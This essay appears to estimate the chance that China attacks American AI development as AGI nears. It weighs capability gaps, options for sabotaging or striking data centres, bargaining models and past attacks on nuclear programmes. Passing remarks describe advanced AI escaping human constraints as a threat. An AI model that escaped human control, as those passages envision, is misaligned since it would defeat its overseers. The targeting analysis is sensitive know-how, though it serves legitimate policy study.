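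This is also why percentage gaps are hard to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of 6 percent for June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford's AI Index. Neither percentage shows how long China would need to catch up, and two models can look nearly equal on tests that both have almost mastered. Cyberattack ability matters more to a defence ministry, and in British and American tests of it, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

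A government deciding whether to fear a rival also cares about the future. scaling01 distinguishes the backward-looking gap in the table from a forward-looking one, the time China will need to reach the current American frontier. Estimates of the forward-looking gap for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, ranged from about 8.6 to 11 months. If the trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch's.

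All of these measures leave out models that companies have not released. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public launch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI), points out that Anthropic's acceleration is much clearer when the data include its internal models. From public models alone, one could argue that the pace of progress had not changed apart from one jump. A government that relied on public releases would tend to underestimate the American lead, especially while it was growing fast. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, which would make the real gap smaller than it looks.

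News about internal progress also comes out late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic's models as of 15 July, nearly four months earlier, had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Once the review was out, nobody needed espionage to learn this. On the same day, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported to the general public that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

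Chinese intelligence may be able to track American companies' technical work before it is published. Delaney expects the companies' security to be too weak to prevent this. Such espionage would bring the perceived gap closer to the real one, but it could also shrink the real one, because a spy with access to a company's results might be able to steal the model. Chinese developers can also learn from American models through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic says it has traced such attempts to Chinese laboratories. If American companies stopped releasing their best models, distillation would become harder and the gap might widen again.

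Chinese leaders could also get a misleading picture from their own companies. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI estimated a gap of about eight months. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that Z.ai could not have trained for. Officials in Beijing might still trust Z.ai more, because CAISI is part of the American government.

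Secrecy can exaggerate a lead as well as hide it. Sarah Kreps argues, in her volume with colleagues, that the main danger is a long period in which rivals may miscalculate because they cannot tell how far each other's AI has progressed. She thinks a faster and more open race could be safer. If she is right, a Chinese government that knew American companies were hiding their best models, but did not know how good those models were, might overestimate the American lead.

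Private ownership of most American AI probably makes little difference. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The military researchers consistently treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

An illustrative range for the second step, again not a forecast, is 60 to 90 percent. Every model at the frontier of Epoch's index since 2023 has been American, which supports a high figure. The main reason to go lower is that the estimate is for a time when AGI is near, perhaps 2032, and by then the Chinese could have caught up or believe they had. Using today's gap as the answer overlooks this. It is also a mistake to require a huge lead at this step and then ask at the next step whether the lead is huge, because that counts the same doubt twice.

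### A lead believed decisive

The third step is that the Chinese leadership, seeing AGI near and the United States ahead, assumes in its planning that the United States is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Leaders act on their own assessments, which can be wrong. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly to end weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. A false belief in a decisive lead therefore counts as much as a true one, while a decisive lead that Beijing failed to notice would not count.

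Suppose, for illustration, that a decisive advantage has only a 10 percent chance of being technically possible, and that Chinese leaders would come to believe in it 60 percent of the time if it is possible and 30 percent of the time if it is not. The probability that they believe in it, which is what this step requires, is then 33 percent (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.30). An analyst who used the 10 percent instead would get a final estimate less than a third as large.

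The technical debate still matters, because leaders are more likely to believe what their own experts find plausible. The case for an explosive lead starts from the acceleration that METR measured. Suppose the United States is six months ahead when AI doubles the pace of American research, while China continues at the old pace. After a year, the United States has made what used to be two years' worth of progress and China has made one year's worth, so the lead has grown from six months' worth of progress to 18.

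If AI also doubled the pace of Chinese research as soon as China reached the same level, China would stay six months behind on the calendar. But each month would now bring twice as much progress, so the lead would still grow to 12 months of progress at the old pace. Delaney adds that the leader could use its AI to interfere with rival projects, and could turn the lead into economic, industrial and eventually military dominance.

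James Fearon accepts that AGI could bring large economic and conventional military advantages but denies that these would be decisive against a nuclear power. He doubts that any state could disarm such a rival or stop all its missiles. Nobody can rehearse a disarming attack on a real adversary, and China could move its weapons at random, cut its command systems off from outside networks and find other ways to deliver warheads. As an illustration, if an attack disabled 95 percent of a 600-warhead arsenal, 30 warheads would survive. Fearon therefore concludes that even a state with a massive lead in AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

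People who expect an explosive lead can reply that Fearon underestimates what a far more capable AI might invent. Delaney agrees that disarming a nuclear rival would be very hard, "possibly even for an early ASI", which leaves open what a later ASI could do. Neither side can settle this by experiment. Fearon's argument is still a strong reason to doubt a decisive advantage in the strict sense, because an attacker who almost succeeds could lose dozens of cities.

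The argument is weaker against fears of outcomes short of total defeat. China's nuclear weapons would deter an invasion, but they might not prevent economic decline, hacking or campaigns to turn the population against the Communist Party. Fearon counts mass subversion among the main dangers of AGI. A Chinese leader could accept everything he says about missiles and still expect the Party to fall. That would be disempowerment by Delaney's definition, but it would not necessarily mean that a rival had a decisive strategic advantage, so the analyst has to decide which of the two the third step requires.

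### What Chinese leaders appear to believe

The evidence on Chinese beliefs is mixed. In *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers four interpretations of whether and how far China's policy is to pursue AGI. He finds some truth in each and calls the overall picture messy and still developing. He thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and may never be.

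Stokes also argues that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because the state would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, and sometimes this would not work. This is a reason to doubt that an American lead would be decisive, but it is little evidence of what the Politburo thinks. An analyst who finds Fearon or Stokes convincing can easily assume that Chinese leaders would too.

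An essay published in November 2026 in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, suggested greater alarm. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the forum post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

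The essay is stronger evidence for Delaney's first premise than for the third step, because Delaney counts an AI takeover as one way China could lose power. It does take an intelligence explosion seriously, which is where the case for a decisive lead begins, but the danger it describes comes from AI that nobody controls. Such AI would not give the United States a decisive advantage. It would threaten China whoever built it, which gives Beijing a reason to seek joint limits as well as a possible reason to attack. If Chinese leaders attacked American laboratories to stop an AI from escaping, they would be going to war for a reason other than fear of a decisive American lead.

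Public writing is also an imperfect guide to war planning. The Party may publish warnings to influence foreign governments or its own officials, and it has good reason to keep its real assessment of American power secret. An American breakthrough could also take China by surprise if influential Chinese figures remained sceptical of large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, while the models continued to improve. Delaney reports that these figures are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that such models will lead to superintelligence.

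All this evidence describes China in 2026, but the third step concerns what its leaders would believe once AGI was near and they knew they were behind. By then they would have seen the technology do much more, and might feel the urgency they now lack. Delaney expects China's awareness to grow greatly in the coming years, which is his main reason for a figure as high as 70 percent.

### The fast-follower strategy

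China might also see the American lead clearly and not mind it much. As a fast follower, it could let the Americans pay for the discoveries and then copy them. Chinese companies have done this well so far, and scaling01 notes that catching up is probably easier than pushing the frontier, since the leader has already shown what works. Mueller suggests a version of this strategy in which China could let the Americans reach AGI first and then make better use of it. CNAS likewise recommends that Washington prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets there first.

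A rival would prevent the leader from gaining a decisive advantage if it could copy AGI in less time than the leader needed to turn AGI into military power. For example, if the United States needed two years after reaching AGI to build weapons that could threaten China's nuclear forces, and China reached AGI six months after the United States, China would have 18 months to use its own AGI to protect those forces before the weapons were ready.

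The strategy works only if the leader stays within reach. A fast enough intelligence explosion could put the frontier too far ahead, and better security could stop China from stealing or distilling American models. Even a stolen model might not be enough, because China has fewer advanced chips and could run fewer copies of it, at lower speeds. A government that had planned to follow might therefore conclude, perhaps within a few months, that it could not. It would then come to believe that the American lead was decisive when it had little time left to act.

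Patell and Guest add that a rival might stay calm because it expects to catch up in AI or gain strength elsewhere, which would make an American advantage temporary. Chinese leaders who thought this could fear several bad years without believing that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage, which by definition lasts.

A reasonable range for the third step would be 10 to 50 percent, as an illustration rather than a forecast. The probability is near the low end if the rival's leaders trust their nuclear deterrent and their ability to catch up quickly, and near the high end if they have watched American AI speed up and no longer expect to keep pace. Delaney's estimate is higher, at 70 percent, because he assumes that the United States develops superintelligence and no other country has anything similar, while the first two steps here require only that AGI is near and that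 the United States is ahead.

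## Estimating whether workable military options exist

A military option is workable if it would delay the rival's AI programme long enough to matter, with consequences the attacker could accept. The fourth step in the chain for China and the United States is the probability that China has such an option, given that AGI is near and that Chinese leaders believe the American lead is decisive.

Chinese leaders' beliefs matter here too. If their generals wrongly advised that a strike would stop American AI for a year, the leaders might order one, and a failed strike could start a war as easily as a successful one. The analyst should therefore word the step as a judgement by Chinese military planners, such as "planners advise the leadership that they can delay American AI by at least six months." An attack's real effectiveness is still the best guide to what competent planners would advise.

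The condition about harm to China overlaps with the fifth step, in which leaders decide whether to use force. To avoid counting the fear of retaliation twice, the analyst can use the fourth step to rule out only options, such as a nuclear exchange, that would be about as bad for China as the American dominance it fears. Every other deterrent then belongs in the fifth step.

### How much delay is enough

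Whether Delaney's six-month delay is enough depends on what China would do with the time. To catch up, China would need a delay as long as the forward-looking gap, which scaling01 put at about 8.6 to 11 months for Mythos Preview. A six-month halt would leave it roughly three to five months short, even if the United States did not retaliate against Chinese data centres.

A delay of a few weeks might be enough if China only wanted to force negotiations, or if it could repeat the attack. Russia would need a much longer delay, because it has no comparable AI programme to catch up with. The probability of a workable option cannot rise as the required delay grows, since any attack that causes a two-year delay also causes a six-month one.

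The attack also has to come in time. MIRI, a research institute that favours halting frontier AI, says in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that any plan to stop a rival by force assumes that outsiders can monitor dangerous progress and that interrupting it prevents superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that monitoring is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks AI that does its own research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that most projections give months to years. If Abecassis is right, an attack that takes a month to prepare would be useless unless China started preparing before it was sure of the danger.

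### Four classes of option

| Option | Claimed effect | Deniability | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Interrupts or corrupts training | High | Lowest, since states already hack one another |
| Covert sabotage | Disables single sites or kills key staff | High for one incident, low for many | Moderate, and higher if people die |
| Conventional strikes | Destroy data centres and power supplies | Very low | Very high |
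| Nuclear use | Sets AI back by years | Very low | Extreme |

The victim of a cyberattack can often repair the damage and start again. Delaney suggests that China could have a more lasting effect by hiding malicious code in an American training run, or merely claiming to have done so, because the United States might then not trust the model with military work. This would delay the military advantage that China fears without slowing the AI itself.

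Covert sabotage could include attacks by criminals whom China had secretly hired. One fire or power failure might look like an accident, but delaying the whole American industry by six months would probably take many of them, and the pattern would point to China.

A conventional strike carries a further danger if the attacker uses missiles that could be mistaken for nuclear ones. Delaney notes that the United States apparently could not tell whether China's long-range missiles were carrying conventional or nuclear warheads. American leaders would have to decide how to respond while the missiles were in the air, and might assume the warheads were nuclear.

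A nuclear attack is the option that would most easily delay AI development enough, but its consequences for the attacker are also the most clearly unacceptable. Delaney cites the argument that a few high-altitude detonations would be enough, and that American defences probably could not intercept every missile. But the United States has a large nuclear arsenal, so a planner would have to expect nuclear retaliation.

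### The dispute over feasibility

MAIM rests on the view that AI projects are easy to sabotage. Michael Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller objected that neither country could hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and Mazarr repeats the objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to emerge from many small advances and several technical approaches, which would leave an attacker with no single project to destroy.

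Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI depends on data centres that cost billions of dollars and are too large and hot to bury easily. They add that security at most AI companies is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. Defending against these threats would take a long time and make the defender less competitive.

They don't directly answer the point about hundreds of targets, partly because the two sides are discussing different attacks. Lax security helps hackers and spies, while the RAND objection is about missiles and bombs, so hacking could be easy even if a disabling strike were impossible. The two sides do conflict over how many sites an attacker would have to disable. Delaney thinks computing power is very centralised at present. If a handful of data centres carried all the frontier training, an attacker would not need to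 hit hundreds of targets, but it might if developers could quickly move the work elsewhere.

Blocking the chip supply would mainly slow later projects, because developers would still have the chips they had already installed. It also would not count as the end event proposed earlier, which requires an attack on targets in the United States.

### Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Before 2026 this debate had almost no direct evidence. On 1 March that year, shortly after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud computing company. AWS said drones "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and another landed near a site in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026; Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). According to Kahn (*Iran’s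 attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026), these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any war. Banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region.

The damage was worse than AWS first thought. In late April the company expected repairs to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). By mid-September it had concluded that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). The March drones may not have caused all the damage in Bahrain, because cruise missiles hit the data centre there months later, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

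The attacks partly support Hendrycks and Khoja, because a few drones put large commercial data centres out of action for more than six months. But most of the UAE sites' customers resumed work in other regions from backups or copied data. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that AWS's revenue reached a record annual rate of $169 billion in the quarter after the attack, and that Amazon planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure and other capital projects in 2026. Losing one site for six months can therefore cause almost no delay for the company that owns it. A frontier training run might be harder to move than a bank's software, because it needs a huge number of chips working together and spare computing capacity is scarce.

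The attacks provide much less evidence about a conflict between nuclear powers. Iran has no nuclear weapons and was already under attack, so it had less to lose from escalating. Its targets were in small neighbouring states within drone range, whereas an ocean separates China from the American mainland. Neither the UAE nor Bahrain could threaten nuclear retaliation.

Iran's motive was different too. Its Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, which runs some of its work on AWS, including intelligence tasks that use Anthropic's Claude. It is not known whether the strikes disrupted any of that work. The strikes were meant to weaken an enemy in a current war, so they do not count as preventive attacks on AI development.

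### Putting numbers on the step

The ranges below are illustrations, not forecasts. They assume that the first three steps have happened and that American data centres are about as exposed as they are now.

| Delay required | Options that might achieve it | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|---|
| A few weeks | Cyberattack or covert sabotage | 80–95% |
| Six months | Sustained sabotage or conventional strikes | 20–70% |
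| Two years or more | Repeated strikes, since the cost rules out nuclear use | 2–15% |

The middle range is wide because the number of sites an attacker would have to disable is disputed. Delaney's position implies a figure near the top of that range. His second premise, which he puts at 60 percent, already requires the attack to succeed, so the chance that China has a workable attack must be at least 60 percent. Multiplying his 60 percent by a separate probability for the fourth step would count the same doubt twice.

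The choice of row also affects the probability of the final step. If the fourth step is likely only because hacking could cause a few weeks' delay, then the chance that the attack leads to 1,000 deaths should be very low.

### Hardening, dispersal and stolen models

The leading state can weaken these options over time. Since the Gulf attacks, the UAE has considered building data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware. Kahn reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested that data centres in the region might need missile defences. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the whole American AI industry more resilient to deter conflict. Mazarr also proposes hiding and dispersing parts of the industry so that nobody could expect a first strike to succeed.

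Simple arithmetic shows how much dispersal could help. Suppose that a project can continue if at least 3 of its n sites survive, and that an attack disables each site with a probability of 80 percent, independently of the others. The attack stops the project if 0, 1 or 2 sites survive:

P(project stops) = 0.8ⁿ + n × 0.2 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹ + [n(n − 1)/2] × 0.2² × 0.8ⁿ⁻²

The probability is about 68 percent with 10 sites and about 21 percent with 20. These numbers are invented, and assuming independence favors the defender, because a single cyberattack could disable all 20 sites if they ran the same faulty software. Dispersal also requires developers to train one model across distant sites.

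Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening data centres in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because a state that fortifies them while ignoring demands for transparency appears to be preparing to dominate. Hardening is also slow and expensive. Delaney points out that even a successful effort might take long enough for China to catch up, in which case the threat of attack alone would have caused a delay.

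A trained model is a long list of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. The leader can therefore keep copies in several places and restart from them after a physical attack, which makes such attacks less useful. Theft may also make attacks unnecessary. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an essay by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that China could probably stay competitive by stealing the weights of American models. That would lower the probability of the third step, but it might slightly raise the probability of the fourth, because a China only a month or two behind would need a shorter delay to catch up.

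Better computer security would prevent much of this theft and stop many cyberattacks, so China would lose both its cheapest way to keep up and its least dangerous way to slow the leader down. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of stealing or sabotaging the best models.

### Options that expire

Leaders have little reason to attack if their military option is weak, but they have a reason to attack early if it is strong and will soon disappear. Suppose Chinese leaders rate the harm from American dominance at 100 and the harm from attacking at 30. They see a 50 percent chance that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage unless they stop it, and they expect to know for certain in a year whether it will, while they still have time to attack. If they never attack, their expected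 harm is 50.

| Chance that an attack works | Expected loss from attacking now | Expected loss from waiting a year | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% now and 20% in a year | 30 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 70 | 50 | Never attack |
| 80% now and 80% in a year | 30 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 40 | 0.5 × (30 + 0.2 × 100) = 25 | Wait, and attack only if the danger is real |
| 80% now and 20% in a year | 40 | 50 | Attack now |

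In the first and third rows, attacking in a year would bring an expected loss of 110 (30 + 0.8 × 100) even if the danger were real, so the leaders would accept American dominance instead. The probability of an attack is therefore 0 in the first row, 50 percent in the second and 100 percent in the third. Moving American data centres underground could make war less likely once the work was finished but more likely while it was under way, especially if the United States announced the plan years in advance.

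An analyst who only lowers the probability of the fourth step as defences improve will miss this effect. China's option this year is equally strong in the second and third rows, so the fourth step has the same probability in both. Only the probability of the fifth step differs, because it should depend on how long the leaders expect their option to last.

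## Estimating whether leaders would choose force

The fifth step is the probability that China's leaders order a preventive attack, given that AGI is near, that their plans assume a decisive American lead, and that their military planners have found a workable option. It depends on how a few people would weigh a war against a future that may never happen. Formal theory describes when attacking would make sense to them. Past decisions about rivals' nuclear programmes show how often leaders in roughly similar positions have attacked, and role-playing exercises give some idea of how China's leaders would argue about the decision.

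### Powell's condition

Powell's finding that large, rapid shifts in power cause war comes from a model simple enough to work through by hand. In every period, two states divide a prize worth 1, which represents everything they dispute. If the declining state fights now, it wins the whole prize permanently with probability p, but its chance of winning falls to p − Δ if it waits one period. War lowers the declining state's payoff by c and the rising state's by k in every period from then on. Both states value the next period at δ times the current one, where δ is between 0 and 1, so an income of 1 per period forever is worth 1/(1 − δ) today.

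If the declining state fights now, it expects p − c per period:

Value of war = (p − c)/(1 − δ)

The rising state can try to buy peace by handing over the whole prize today, which is worth 1. From the next period on, though, it could fight and expect 1 − (p − Δ) − k per period, and it will never settle for less than that. The declining state can therefore get at most p − Δ + k per period later on:

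Value of the best possible peace = 1 + δ(p − Δ + k)/(1 − δ)

No bargain prevents war if the first value is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives:

δΔ > (1 − δ)(1 − p) + c + δk

The left side is the coming shift in power. On the right, c + δk is what the two states save by not fighting, and (1 − δ)(1 − p) is the value of the extra amount the rising state can offer today.

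In Powell's published version, war destroys a fraction d of the prize instead of imposing a separate cost on each side. Powell's general rule is that bargaining fails when the shift in power is larger than the surplus from avoiding a fight, and substituting c and k gives the inequality above. If both states care almost as much about the future as about today, that inequality reduces to Δ > c + k, and Powell's reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d. The shift has to outweigh the cost of the war in both versions, but the thresholds differ slightly. If a war costs a fifth of the prize in total, the threshold is 0.20 in the version with separate costs and 0.25 in Powell's.

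Suppose p is 0.5, δ is 0.95, and c and k are both 0.1. The right side is then 0.025 + 0.1 + 0.095 = 0.22, and dividing by 0.95 gives a threshold of about 0.23. The declining state would accept a fall in its chance of winning from 50 percent to 30 percent, but would attack to prevent a fall to 25 percent. The threshold is higher if leaders care less about the future, rising to 0.35 when δ is 0.80.

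### Small changes in belief

Chinese leaders could not be certain that American AI would bring such a shift. Suppose they fear a shift of 0.5, which would leave China with no chance of winning a later war, and believe it will come with probability q. If they have to decide before they find out, the expected shift, 0.5q, replaces Δ. The condition becomes 0.475q > 0.22, so they attack if q is above about 0.46.

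Leaders who put the danger at 40 percent would therefore keep the peace but would attack if one intelligence briefing raised their estimate to 50 percent. Near the threshold, a small change in belief moves the probability of the fifth step from near zero to near one.

An analyst outside the government does not know the threshold, so the analyst's estimate of the chance of attack rises less abruptly as q increases. Suppose the analyst thinks that c and k have the same value, which is equally likely to be anything from 0.05 to 0.20. The threshold for q could then be anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.87. The analyst should estimate a 23 percent chance of attack if Chinese leaders put q at 0.40, and a 56 percent chance if they put it at 0.60.

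In the chain, however, the third step already largely determines q. It requires Chinese leaders to plan on the assumption that the United States is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, so they presumably think this more likely than not. An analyst who lowers the probability of the fifth step because those leaders might doubt the American lead is counting the same doubt twice. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that intelligence on a rival's AI is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a war, but this too applies mostly to the third step. It affects the fifth only if leaders want more certainty before starting a war than before writing a plan, as they well might.

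### When the war could be nuclear

If c and k are both 0.6, a level that could represent nuclear war, fighting is worth 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 per period to the declining state, so it would do better to give up the entire prize. The threshold for Δ is now about 1.26. The shift cannot exceed 0.5, because a state cannot lose more than its current chance of winning, so no possible shift is large enough to cause war.

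The probability at the fifth step would be close to zero for China and the United States if every attack led to nuclear war, but leaders might expect a limited attack to stay conventional. With a shift of 0.5, the declining state attacks as long as each side's expected cost is below about 0.23. If an attack costs each side 0.1 when it stays conventional and 0.6 when it turns nuclear, the expected cost reaches 0.23 when the chance of nuclear escalation is about 26 percent. Leaders who put that chance at 10 percent could still find an attack worthwhile.

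The model also assumes that the worst possible peace leaves the declining state with nothing. Patell and Guest consider a worse outcome, which they call trampling, in which the leading state uses its advantage to end its rival's existence as an independent country. They think a government that feared this might accept the risk of nuclear war. In the model, leaders would choose war if they hated the prospect enough. Suppose they rate the destruction of their state at −0.5 per period, whether it comes through defeat or submission, and are sure that it will follow if they don't fight. War at a cost of 0.6 is then worth −0.35 per period on average, while peace is worth −0.425 even if they hold the whole prize for one last period, so they would fight. If they share Fearon's view that a nuclear deterrent would survive any American lead in AI, they have much less reason to expect trampling.

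The war in Powell's model also eliminates one of the two states, which most preventive attacks do not. A strike on data centres would bring smaller losses and mainly delay the shift in power. The analyst estimating the chance of a limited strike should therefore count only the part of the shift that the strike would prevent, which may be small if the Americans can rebuild in six months.

### Promises, and leaders' own interests

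In Powell's model, the rising state has no way to commit itself to a promise. If it could, the size of the shift in power would not matter. With the original costs of 0.1, the declining state stays at peace as long as it expects at least 0.37 of the prize in every later period. Suppose the United States promised China 0.5, and China would get only 0.1 if the United States broke the promise. To stay at peace, China would have to be at least about 67 percent sure that the United States would keep its promise.

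China would have to place a lot of confidence in a promise from a country that is about to become far stronger. Patell and Guest describe two obstacles to this. The penalties that keep a government honest today, such as damage to its reputation, may seem trivial compared with what it could gain from a decisive advantage. The decision-makers or their aims may also change, so even a sincere promise from one president gives China little assurance about the next. An aggressive government could make the same promise while it waited for its AI to mature.

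Leaders' interests may also differ from their country's. Powell describes a case in which war benefits the faction in power although both states would be better off with a settlement. Suppose that this faction keeps 90 percent of the state's resources for itself, that war destroys a fifth of what is in dispute, and that the state has an even chance of winning. If the faction would have a 90 percent chance of staying in power after a victory but only a 50 percent chance after a settlement, no settlement is acceptable to both sides. If its chance after a settlement were 60 percent, an acceptable settlement would exist. This fits the fear, discussed earlier, that a dominant United States would undermine the Communist Party without invading China. The Party's leaders could then prefer a war that most Chinese people would be better off without.

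A state may also consider preventive war because deterring a rival is expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if the United States had to maintain its deterrent against the Soviet Union indefinitely, the cost "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. Eisenhower did not start a preventive war, but Powell quotes the letter as an example of a leader who considered one because of the cost of deterrence, even though he believed deterrence would work.

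*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a bleaker result with a different model, which treats the race between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both commit sabotage even though their economies would grow fastest if neither did. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the option of striking first, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Shared dangers, such as AI that escapes control, can create conditions for cooperation.

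Sabotage is worthwhile in the basic version of Root's game because of the payoffs Root assumes, so the result is not evidence that real leaders would attack. The model suits cyberattacks, which are moves in a continuing contest, better than it suits a war. Both models also leave out other ways a lagging state could spend its money, including trying to catch up.

### How often states have attacked nuclear programmes

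Governments have faced a similar choice whenever a rival tried to build nuclear weapons. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) studied when states attacked, or considered attacking, nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons between 1941 and 2000. Fuhrmann's later survey, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, reviews individual cases up to about 2012, including some in which the target had nuclear weapons. The table sorts the survey's main cases.

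| Situation | Attacked | Considered it but did not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Target without nuclear weapons, during a war | Allies on a German-held plant in Norway (1942–44); Iran on Iraq (1980); Iraq on Iran (from 1984); United States on Iraq (1991) | |
| Target without nuclear weapons, outside a full-scale war | Israel on Iraq (1981); United States on Iraq (1993); United States and Britain on Iraq (1998); Israel on Syria (2007) | United States on China (early 1960s); Egypt on Israel (1967); Soviet Union on South Africa (1970s); India on Pakistan (1980s); Pakistan on India (1984); South Korea on North Korea (1991); United States on North Korea (1994); United States on Syria (2007) |
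| Target with nuclear weapons | Iraq on Israel (1991, during the Gulf War; the missiles missed) | United States on the Soviet Union (1950s); Soviet Union on China (1969); Libya on Israel (1981) |

The middle row is the natural source for a base rate, with 4 attacks in 12 cases, or 33 percent. The American and British strikes on Iraq in the 1990s are doubtful cases, since they followed a war Iraq had already lost and the one in 1993 was meant to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors. Without them, the rate is 2 in 10, or 20 percent.

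Iran belongs in this row too. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025, and both attacked Iran again in 2026. Counting all these strikes as one case raises the rates to 5 in 13 and 3 in 11. So leaders who seriously considered an attack outside a full-scale war went ahead between 20 and 40 percent of the time.

The true rate could fall above or below that range. It may be lower because governments rarely publish plans they dropped, so the list probably omits some cases of restraint. It may be higher because the fifth step assumes that leaders think their rival is about to dominate them, and many leaders in the right-hand column never thought so.

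The cases in the bottom row are closer to the situation of China and the United States. The only attack among them came during a war, and the other three cases ended without an attack. Three cases are too few to conclude much from, because even if leaders in this position attacked half the time, all three would hold back one time in eight.

### What made attacks more likely

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack if they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or otherwise behave aggressively, and that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter them. Their statistical model links attacks to a history of violent conflict between the two states, with a coefficient of 2.845 and a standard error of 1.006. Another team got the same figures from the original data and code, according to FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and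 Peace*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, which confirms the calculation but not the choice of model. The standard error is large enough that the link could be much weaker or much stronger than the estimate.

The finding about retaliation is the most likely to mislead an analyst of AI. Every target in the 2010 study lacked nuclear weapons, so the finding doesn't show that China would be equally willing to risk a nuclear response. Fuhrmann's own survey also includes several cases in which the expected consequences of an attack did matter. The United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe. India's government feared international condemnation if it bombed Pakistan's enrichment plant, and George W. Bush turned down an Israeli request to bomb Syria's reactor because he expected "severe blowback". These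 reasons come from officials and memoirs, which may make the decisions look more careful than they were, but they are hard to reconcile with a rule that expected consequences don't deter leaders.

Fuhrmann also notes that attackers have preferred programmes with a single vulnerable site, such as the reactors in Iraq and Syria. He counted six Iranian facilities that an attacker would probably need to destroy, and thought this made success much less likely. Israel and the United States attacked anyway in 2025, so having many sites protects a programme less than it seemed to in 2012. This weakens the argument that dispersed data centres would deter China.

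The target's type of government also matters. All the strikes on countries without nuclear weapons hit non-democracies, which Fuhrmann attributes to a fear that autocrats are less predictable and less bound by international norms. If this pattern holds, it makes a Chinese attack on the United States less likely and an American attack on China more likely. It would be unwise to rely on the pattern for the Chinese case, because the Communist Party may not see American democracy as a reason to feel safer.

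### China in the 1960s

The United States and the Soviet Union both considered attacking China's nuclear programme and decided against it. President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing and covert paramilitary raids, according to the National Security Archive (2001), a research group that publishes declassified documents. Kennedy's aides and CIA officials also discussed military action with senior officials from Taiwan. Fuhrmann adds that the options included using tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland.

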